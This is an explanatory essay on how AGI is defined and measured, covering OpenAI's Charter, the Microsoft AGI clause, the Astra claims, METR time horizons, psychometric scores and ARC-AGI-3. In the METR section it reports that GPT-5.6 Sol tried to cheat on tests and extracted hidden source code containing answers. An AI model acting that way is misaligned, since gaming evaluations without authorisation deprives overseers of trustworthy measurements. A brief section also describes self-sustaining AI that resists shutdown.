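In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

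When this promise applies depends on what "highly autonomous" means. A rival whose systems reliably complete the work people assign them could be close to AGI if execution autonomy is enough, but might be far from it if an AGI must choose its own final goals. A safety-conscious project would probably try not to build a machine that adopts goals nobody assigned, so under the second reading the promise might never apply to the projects it describes. That is another reason to prefer the weaker reading, which requires only execution autonomy.

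The promise also leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is value-aligned and how close it is to AGI. It covers only a project that gets close before OpenAI does, so OpenAI could argue that the promise no longer applies once the company has AGI.

Altman's *Our principles* (April 2026) set out new principles for OpenAI. It kept the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but it did not define AGI or repeat the Charter's promise. The closest Altman came to repeating it was saying that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described the new principles as less about the future and more about the present. Altman did not say that they replace the Charter, so the promise may still stand.

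### The Microsoft agreement

Starting with its 2019 investment, Microsoft also had a clause about AGI in its agreement with OpenAI. In essence, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through the companies' public statements and press reports. Huxiu explains the clause as a way to protect the Charter's mission. On its account, Microsoft could profit from what came before AGI, but AGI itself would be too important to belong to one company.

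| Version | How the parties would establish AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | No public test; OpenAI licensed "pre-AGI technologies" | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| 2023 agreement, as reported in December 2024 | OpenAI has systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to confidential research methods if AGI came before the end of 2030 |
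| April 2026 | No test | Nothing; the terms run to fixed dates |

The news site The Information reported the $100 billion figure from documents that OpenAI had given to investors. It was the total profit that the company's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. This test has almost nothing in common with the Charter's definition. If a hundred million people paid for an assistant that does nothing between requests, the profits might pass the threshold without much autonomy. A system that outperformed people at most jobs might fail the test if competition drove its price down to its running costs. Accountants could at least check profits against the threshold, but the wording concerned the ability to generate profits, which is harder to establish than profits already made.

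The October 2025 panel addressed a different weakness, OpenAI's ability to end Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI itself. OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to resist, so an independent judge made sense. But the panel still needed a definition to apply. In February 2026, the companies jointly said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed, but they did not state the definition. If the definition used the Charter's wording, the panel would have had to decide what counts as "highly autonomous", with very large sums at stake.

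The companies removed the problem two months later. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would keep a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report, puts the share at 20%. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses the company for its customers, agreed. After seven years, the two companies had replaced a definition of AGI with fixed dates, which do not require a panel to interpret.

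### The arrival claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the press briefing, where OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". He said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He closed the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era".

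Five months earlier, a formal declaration of AGI could have started the process for ending some of Microsoft's rights. By September, a declaration would no longer have had that effect. The new safeguards on Astra were instead a response to its cybersecurity skills, which had reached the Critical threshold in OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework.

Brockman was less guarded in Thompson's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), recorded before the launch, where he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Huxiu reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told *Time* about a week before the launch that the company was not quite at AGI, but that by the end of 2026 it would have an internal system he would call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put OpenAI about 80% of the way there. All three presumably knew what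 the company's systems could do, so they probably disagreed about what AGI means.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, went further that weekend and declared that AGI had arrived. Duprey (2026), in *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*, reports that he said this on X in response to news that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. Huang mentioned more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors, and Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, adds that another 400,000 were on the way. A chipmaker has an obvious interest in the idea that more chips produce general intelligence. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was the second time that year he had made the claim.

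Wu (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, recalls that in 2024 Huang thought AGI possible within five years if it meant passing almost every exam that people have designed. Exams are a poor substitute for work, but that claim included a test, which his September 2026 statement did not.

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, examined both men's claims in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. It therefore assessed Astra against many tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

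The comparison produces no single verdict. Astra has direct results on some tests. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, it scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. To pass the Lovelace Test, a system must originate something that its designers cannot account for. It could do so while working on an assigned task, so the test does not require self-directed goal setting. Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, which measures whether machines can do the jobs that people are paid to do, is the closest on the list to the Charter. In another test, by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, success at eight of ten very different tasks counts as strong evidence of generality.

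The AGI Society also insisted on distinguishing between systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The Society counts this as evidence about OpenAI's systems in general, but does not credit Astra with the discovery. Because the Charter's definition refers to "systems" in the plural, one could argue that it applies to all of a company's models together. In that case, calling Astra AGI would be a category error.

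Researchers' reactions depended on what they wanted from the term. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), that AGI had arrived with the first large language models, because they could already do an open-ended range of things. Ben Goertzel, one of the field's pioneers, had been using Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. His complaint carries less weight under the Charter, because speed counts there. To a client, a lawyer who drafts equally good contracts in a tenth of the time outperforms her colleagues.

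### Astra measured against the Charter

Tests of professional and computer work offer the most direct evidence of whether a system meets the Charter's definition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these scores for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Kind of work | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | Operating ordinary computer software, with credit for partly finished tasks | 72.6% | 65.7% |
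| Internal database migration tasks | Moving data between systems | 63.9% | 42.7% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% | 53.6% |
| AutomationBench | Business processes resembling real office work | 41.4% | 18.1% |
| Internal data science tasks | Analysing data | 40.9% | 30.5% |

Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score on AutomationBench, which is rapid progress. But these percentages don't show whether Astra outperforms people, because they measure success against each test's own standard. Professionals might also score well below 100% on some of these tests, and a system that succeeds less often than they do could still be better value if it costs far less.

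Epoch AI, a research group, made a more direct comparison. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version than the one Brockman and Huang praised. Epoch is a single employer with demanding research work, so this doesn't settle how Astra would do in a call centre or an accounts department. But there are also many physical jobs that a language model can't do at all, and together with Epoch's results, they make it very hard to argue that Astra outperforms humans at *most* valuable work.

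The case for calling Astra highly autonomous is stronger. OpenAI reports that Astra spends about 40 minutes on an average OSWorld task, moving between programs without a person choosing each step. Huxiu cites Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor with early access to the model, as saying it could work on a single project for days, but also warns that most of the glowing examples came from people with early access or ties to OpenAI. Mia Glaese, an OpenAI researcher, said at the launch that she expected people to delegate more complex work, "with humans directing the work at a much higher level". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) describes this as a shift from prompting AI to supervising it. A person supplies the goal in both cases.

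Astra also asks more questions, which makes its autonomy harder to judge. In one demonstration, OpenAI asked both models to build a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. According to Huxiu, GPT-5.6 Sol worked in silence for over 13 minutes and delivered a finished site, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. If autonomy means working without human input, Sol was more autonomous. But an employer would probably trust Astra with more, because it identified the missing fact that would ruin the work. OpenAI says that when a user doesn't reply, Astra makes sensible assumptions about minor matters and waits for an answer on consequential ones. This behavior combines good goal inference with a tendency to leave important choices to the user.

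Astra falls short of the Charter's definition of AGI mainly because it does not yet outperform people at most economically valuable work. Giving it final goals of its own would not raise its score on AutomationBench.

### What a time horizon measures

People often cite time horizons as evidence that AI systems are becoming more autonomous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time. Length here is the time a human expert needs for the task. The 80% time horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate.

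METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. The model attempts every task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

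Huxiu reports that Astra can complete 12-hour tasks with 50% reliability and 70-minute tasks with 80% reliability. These figures are second-hand and need some caution. If they are right, a manager who wanted Astra to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% would have to choose tasks about a tenth as long. Without close supervision, many employers would find it hard to use a worker who fails at half of all day-long assignments, so the 80% figure is probably the better guide to how much they could delegate.

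Huxiu describes its figures as how long Astra can work independently, and the AGI Society lists METR's work under "measures of autonomous task duration". METR rejects this interpretation. A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A model with a 12-hour horizon might need only an hour or two for a task that takes a person 12 hours. Conversely, a simple program that checks a thermometer every minute can run unattended for years without having a long time horizon in METR's sense.

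A long time horizon is good evidence of execution autonomy. METR's longer tasks can't be split into independent pieces. A typical one is debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new problem, so the model has to form subgoals, notice when they fail and replace them. But METR always supplies the goal, and it designs the tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. If a model's horizon grew from 12 hours to a year, that would show that it could carry out a year-long assignment, but not whether it could choose a worthwhile assignment or would want one.

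The measure has become less precise as models have improved. METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks in use in May 2026. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. In June, METR found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. Sol tried to cheat more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Nobody had authorised that step, but it served the goal of passing the test, so it was an unwelcome use of execution autonomy and not a sign of self-chosen final goals.

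METR has since added tasks that depend more on judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task required models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's researchers scored these and considered none useful. Designing a useful evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring, so the task tests a limited form of task selection, even though METR requested the work. Models are improving quickly at tasks with checkable answers, partly because developers can train them by rewarding correct answers. Training a model to choose a research direction this way is harder, since nobody may know for years whether the choice was right.

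## The psychometric definition, which leaves autonomy out

Psychologists measure a person's intelligence with a set of tests, and the same can be done with a machine. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" at least equal those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the AI critic Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a specialist in human intelligence testing.

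Versatility here corresponds to generality, and proficiency to performance. The definition does not mention autonomy. Aguilera Briones notes that its structure implies that autonomy is excluded, but doesn't show whether prompted performance is enough.

### Ten domains with ten points each

The definition is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a widely used model of human cognitive abilities. Psychologists developed it through factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of test scores that rise and fall together. People who do well on one test of visual puzzles, for example, tend to do well on others, which suggests a shared ability behind them. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

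Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten domains from the broad abilities and give each one ten points, which they divide among narrower skills. Mathematics, for instance, has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. A system's AGI Score is the sum of the points it earns, excluding physical skills, and a system that scores 100% is AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
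|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage because they could not keep learning from experience after training. Users worked around this by putting whole document collections into a model's working memory or connecting it to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of generality. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) judged that only memory storage needed a breakthrough and that ordinary research and engineering would probably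 close the other gaps. Adam Khoja is also one of the definition's 33 authors.

These totals depend on judgement. The framework describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so that graders can use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but two careful graders could give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

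The scores are now mainly of historical interest, and there don't seem to be any for 2026 models. In August 2026, the definition's official web page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. That September, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5's results as its "frontier-model scores" to represent current machine ability.

Newer evidence suggests that models' abilities remain uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved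 visual perception, a domain in which GPT-5 had earned only four points. The exam doesn't produce an AGI Score, so its results don't show how far the total has risen.

### Where goals appear in the tests

Two skills in the reasoning domain, planning and adaptation, involve goals most directly. Each is worth one point out of a hundred.

Planning means devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal. In the paper's example, a traveller wants to spend 14 days in London, Bucharest and Reykjavik, with a set number of days in each, and must meet a friend in Bucharest near the end. Direct flights connect only some of the cities. The system has to find an order that works. GPT-5 earned the point for this task, which is a small test of execution autonomy because the traveller has already chosen the goal.

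Adaptation, on which GPT-5 scored zero, means working out an unstated rule from feedback. The example is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told which, and learns only whether each choice was right. The task resembles goal inference because the tester has fixed what counts as success and the test-taker has to discover it.

The closest thing to initiative is a skill in the memory domain: remembering a user's preferences and applying them "consistently and unprompted over time". If the head of the battery laboratory once asked for all temperatures in kelvin, the assistant should still use kelvin a month later without a reminder. But she chose the preference, and the assistant applies it only in work she requests.

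None of the ten domains tests task selection or self-directed goal setting, and motivation does not appear. The battery laboratory's assistant could score 100% without ever having started a project. Burnell and colleagues later treated goals more broadly, and their ten faculties include the ability to set and maintain goals.

The definition does, however, require memory storage, which a self-directed system would need. An assistant that forgets everything overnight cannot pursue its own number theory project for a month. The models in Szeider's experiment could continue their projects from one cycle to the next because the software passed on their notes. A system with full marks for memory storage would not need software to do this.

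### Separate names for AI that acts alone

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss autonomous systems under other names. They define several kinds of strategically important AI, some of which they say "can arrive before or after AGI". Three of these depend heavily on acting without people.

| Type | What it can do | Autonomy it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Sustaining AI | Operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence | Execution autonomy and some task selection |
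| Recursive AI | Carry out all of AI research and development without human input, producing markedly more advanced AI | Execution autonomy and extensive task selection |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, making human labour economically obsolete | Execution autonomy and extensive task selection |

The last column is an interpretation, since the paper does not grade autonomy. None of the three definitions requires final goals that nobody assigned. Self-Sustaining AI comes closest, because a system might defend its existence for its own sake. But a person could also give it that goal, or it could protect itself to finish another assignment.

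These systems could arrive before or after AGI. A Self-Sustaining AI might be good at earning money, renting computers and copying itself, yet be unable to follow a film or judge whether two musical notes match. It would fall short of AGI but could still be very hard to shut down. Conversely, the laboratory's assistant could reach 100% and still stop working as soon as the laboratory closed its account. Recursive AI could also come before AGI if a system were excellent at AI research but weak at hearing and vision. Companies' safety rules already have separate thresholds for automated AI research.

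Replacement AI is the closest of the three to OpenAI's Charter definition, but it covers almost all tasks, including physical ones. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately separate AGI from economic value. They note that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. This is also a good reason to doubt the $100 billion profit test in OpenAI's former agreement with Microsoft.

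Separate names are useful for anyone worried about a particular danger. A government that wants to know whether an AI system could survive an attempt to switch it off should test for that directly, because an AGI Score, even one of 100%, doesn't measure that ability.

### Adding autonomy as an eleventh domain

Adding autonomy to the definition as an eleventh domain, also worth ten points, would raise the maximum score to 110. GPT-5 would then score 57/110, or 51.8%, if it got no points for autonomy, and 67/110, or 60.9%, if it got all ten.

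| System | Ten domains | Eleven, with no autonomy | Eleven, with full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 24.5% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 51.8% | 60.9% |
| A system with full marks in the original ten | 100% | 90.9% | 100% |

Autonomy therefore makes a difference of about nine percentage points to the AGI score. GPT-5 is a little over halfway to AGI in either case, and its improvement on GPT-4 was more than three times as large as that difference.

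If autonomy were a necessary condition for AGI, a system without it would fail whatever its score. GPT-5 scores 57%, so it fails with or without this condition. But a system with full marks in the ten domains and no initiative counts as AGI under the ten-domain definition, and adding the condition would disqualify it.

The two approaches differ less than they seem to if AGI requires exactly 100%, because every domain is then already necessary. The system in the last row of the table would fail with 90.9%. The approaches differ more when people accept a lower threshold. Khoja and Hiscott, for example, discuss when a company will release a model that scores above 95%. Khoja gave this a 50% chance by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, and later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast. With eleven domains, a system that was perfect in the other ten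 could pass 95% with about half marks for autonomy. It could pass a 90% threshold with no marks for autonomy.

It would also be hard to decide what earns the ten points. Execution autonomy would be fairly easy to score, because testers can compare the length and difficulty of the tasks that systems and people complete alone. Comparison with people helps little in scoring self-directed goal setting. Nearly every adult has some goals that nobody assigned, so a test of whether a person has any would give almost everyone full marks.

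### A score that penalises uneven abilities

An average can hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues note that amnesia would severely limit a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage. They recommend reporting the full profile of scores as well as the total.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025), published the same month, proposes combining the scores with a generalised mean instead. This raises each score to a power *p*, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/*p*. When *p* is 1, it is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean.

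A system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another has an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18. A system that scores 50 on both gets 50 on all three measures. Fourati's coherence score is the average of the results as *p* goes from 1 down to −1, so a system does well only if it has no very weak domain.

| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Coherence score |
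|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

(Fourati gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58%, one point above the 57% in the current version of *A Definition of AGI*.)

Most of the gap between GPT-5's ordinary average of 58% and its coherence score of 24% comes from its zero for memory. Fourati simulated a successor that scores 30% in that domain and is otherwise identical to GPT-5. The successor's ordinary average would be only three points higher, but by Fourati's formula its coherence score would be more than twice as high, at roughly 55%.

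This sensitivity is partly intended, but it makes the measure fragile. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's 16% at *p* = 0 depends on the number chosen. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. That is weak support, because the percentages measure different things and could easily be close by chance.

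If autonomy were added as an eleventh domain, the method would penalize its absence more than an ordinary average would, but would not make it a strict requirement. A system with full marks in the other ten domains and zero for autonomy would have an ordinary average of 90.9% but a coherence score of under 40%.

A lack of autonomy deserves such a heavy penalty only if it cripples the other abilities. Fourati argues for penalising weak domains on the grounds that abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs durable storage. A lack of initiative doesn't seem to do comparable damage. The laboratory's assistant can repair a simulation just as well whether it notices the fault itself or someone points it out. Learning may be an exception, since people acquire much of what they know through curiosity, but a developer can choose what a machine learns.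 So the argument for penalising amnesia does not easily apply to a system that acts only when asked.

### Whether a human test carries over to machines

In a human intelligence test, the examiner supplies the tasks and assumes that the person will try. Psychologists can leave motivation out of a measure of intelligence because people have goals of their own, such as keeping a job or feeding their children, and use their abilities to pursue them. A machine might have no such goals, and then it could be much less like a capable adult with the same score.

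Psychologists built CHC theory by applying factor analysis to tests of ability, which strengthens this objection. Factor analysis can find only differences that show up in the test results, and everyone who took the tests already had desires and plans. That the theory leaves out motivation is therefore poor evidence that general intelligence doesn't need it.

Human tests may also measure something different when machines take them. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes a study that ranked language models by their scores on human psychometric tests. The ranking did not match how the models behaved on related tasks, and for sexism and racism it ran in the opposite direction. These results concern attitudes more than cognitive abilities, so they bear only indirectly on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests.

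The paper also reports that, on a set of four benchmarks, a single underlying dimension accounted for 92% of the variation among models in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived. If one new training method can change how machine abilities group together that much, a map of human abilities may not fit them for long. Burnell and colleagues, who also start from human cognition, think some parts of it probably won't be relevant to artificial systems.

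The best reply is that intelligence tests for people also measure ability and not ambition. If a chemist lost all initiative after a brain injury but still answered every question as well as before, her score would stay the same, and it would be natural to say that she had lost her drive but kept her intelligence. If a lack of drive doesn't lower a person's score, there is no obvious reason for it to lower a machine's. People who need to know about drive can measure it separately. Chojecki takes this view, describing the CHC-based definition as covering what a system can think and an autonomy scale as covering what it can reliably do.

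Defenders of the definition can add that initiative is easy to supply. A short program can start the laboratory's assistant every morning and prompt it to identify what needs doing, whereas nobody could fix GPT-5's memory so easily. But this argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of the framework. Hendrycks and colleagues don't accept a search engine as a substitute for memory, so by the same standard they shouldn't accept a scheduling program as a substitute for initiative. Burnell and colleagues could more easily accept the argument, because they propose to test the whole system, including its built-in tools.

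The reply works well for motivation but less well for the skill of choosing goals. Deciding which of five battery chemistries should get next year's budget takes knowledge, foresight and a sense of what matters, and some people are much better at it than others. This skill is a cognitive ability by any ordinary standard, but the ten domains test only parts of it. Hendrycks and colleagues could cover the rest with the kind of task-selection test that would also fit Levels of AGI, comparing a system's choices with those of well-educated adults.

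## ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out an unstated goal

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objected that a test of skill can reward preparation as much as intelligence. With unlimited built-in knowledge or training experience, a system can become highly skilled at any number of tasks but barely generalise beyond them. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how much generalisation the tasks demanded. He did not present this as the "one true" definition.

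The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, applies the same idea to AGI. It counts a system as AGI if it can learn every skill people can, just as efficiently.

Neither definition specifies who sets the goal. A skill needs a task, but the task could come from a tester, an employer or the learner. The battery laboratory's assistant could qualify by quickly learning whatever tasks the chemists gave it. Aguilera Briones infers from this that Chollet's definition neither requires nor rules out autonomous goal setting.

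The Foundation's first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, used static puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule is hidden, but the goal of producing the missing grid is obvious. ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation released in March 2026, hides the goal as well.

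### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small games, 25 of them public. The Foundation keeps the rest private so that developers can't train models on them. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's paper on the test, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and each turn either presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

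In the public game s5i5, the grid contains coloured mechanisms that lengthen, shorten and rotate when the player clicks on certain cells. Nobody tells the player which cells these are. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* quotes notes that OpenAI's model Astra made on the eighth and last level, and they show how the moves work:

1. Clicking the cell at (59, 11) lengthens the mechanism in colour 14.
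2. Clicking (39, 4) shortens the one in colour 9, and clicking (49, 18) rotates part of the machinery.
3. Astra records the level, the current rotation and the length of each mechanism.
4. It plans to extend the colour 8 mechanism to length 3, retract colour 10 to length 2, and then shorten colour 8 to length 1.
5. The level ends when the grid reaches a state that the designers defined as a win.

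The plan extends colour 8 and then shortens it again, so the longer length was apparently only a subgoal. Making such a plan requires execution autonomy. Knowing which final state to aim for is a separate problem, which the first level of each game is meant to help with. That level is easy enough that a player may win by luck, see what ended it, and guess that later levels work in a similar way. The Foundation checked that a program making up to a million random moves could not beat the later levels, so luck is little help there.

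### Counting moves against people

To measure human performance, the Foundation paid more than 450 members of the public to play the games in San Francisco. They saw each game once, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says they received the same prompt as the AI systems. The Foundation kept only games that at least two people finished, which is the basis for its claim that humans can solve 100% of them. But by its published counts, people finished the public games in only 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, while only two of fourteen finished one of the hardest.

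An AI system's score depends on how many actions it needs. For each level, the formula is:

score = (*h* / *a*)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the system took and *h* is the human baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it scores 25% for that level. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Only actions that affect the game count, so a system can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

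Later levels count more toward the score. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes five fifteenths. A system that completes only the first three levels can therefore earn at most 40%. The Foundation also caps the credit for unusually efficient play, so that one lucky shortcut can't make up for failures elsewhere.

At launch, the second-best of about ten players set the baseline. The Foundation changed it in April to roughly the median, partly because a single lucky run could set an unreasonable standard. Under ARC Prize's scoring documentation, if four people complete a level, the third-best sets the baseline. People who never completed the level don't count, so the standard is still higher than the average player meets. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3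 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* noted at launch that the 100% for people and the percentages for machines are not on the same scale.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The best of the four frontier models that the Foundation tested at launch scored 0.5%. The table shows how quickly scores changed after that. In the standard setup, a model can carry only its visible notes from one request to the next, while the provider adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning.

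| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

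The May and July scores come from OpenAI and from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *Claude Opus 5* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and for Gemini. Sources give slightly different scores for Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard setup. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), and Faisal gave 81.2% in December. The model's 97.7% is from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that doesn't label the setups, but a score that high almost certainly comes from the adapter.

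A system can earn some points by searching for a winning combination by chance. In a preview contest in summer 2025, the winning program scored 12.58%, largely by trying as many promising actions as it could. Astra's results are hard to explain that way because, with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need much more exploration than people even when they won, but found that once a frontier model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. Astra must have been identifying the right goals early, because it used too few actions to have spent many on wrong ones.

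### A model or a whole system

The two setups differ mostly in how they handle memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that in the official setup, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game anew each turn from a record of its moves and brief notes. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize has reported both kinds of score since September.

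Both the better model and the better memory contributed to Astra's 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the score to the harness, the software around the model. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort without it. But the model mattered too, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with very similar settings, even though it played the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for Astra's score.

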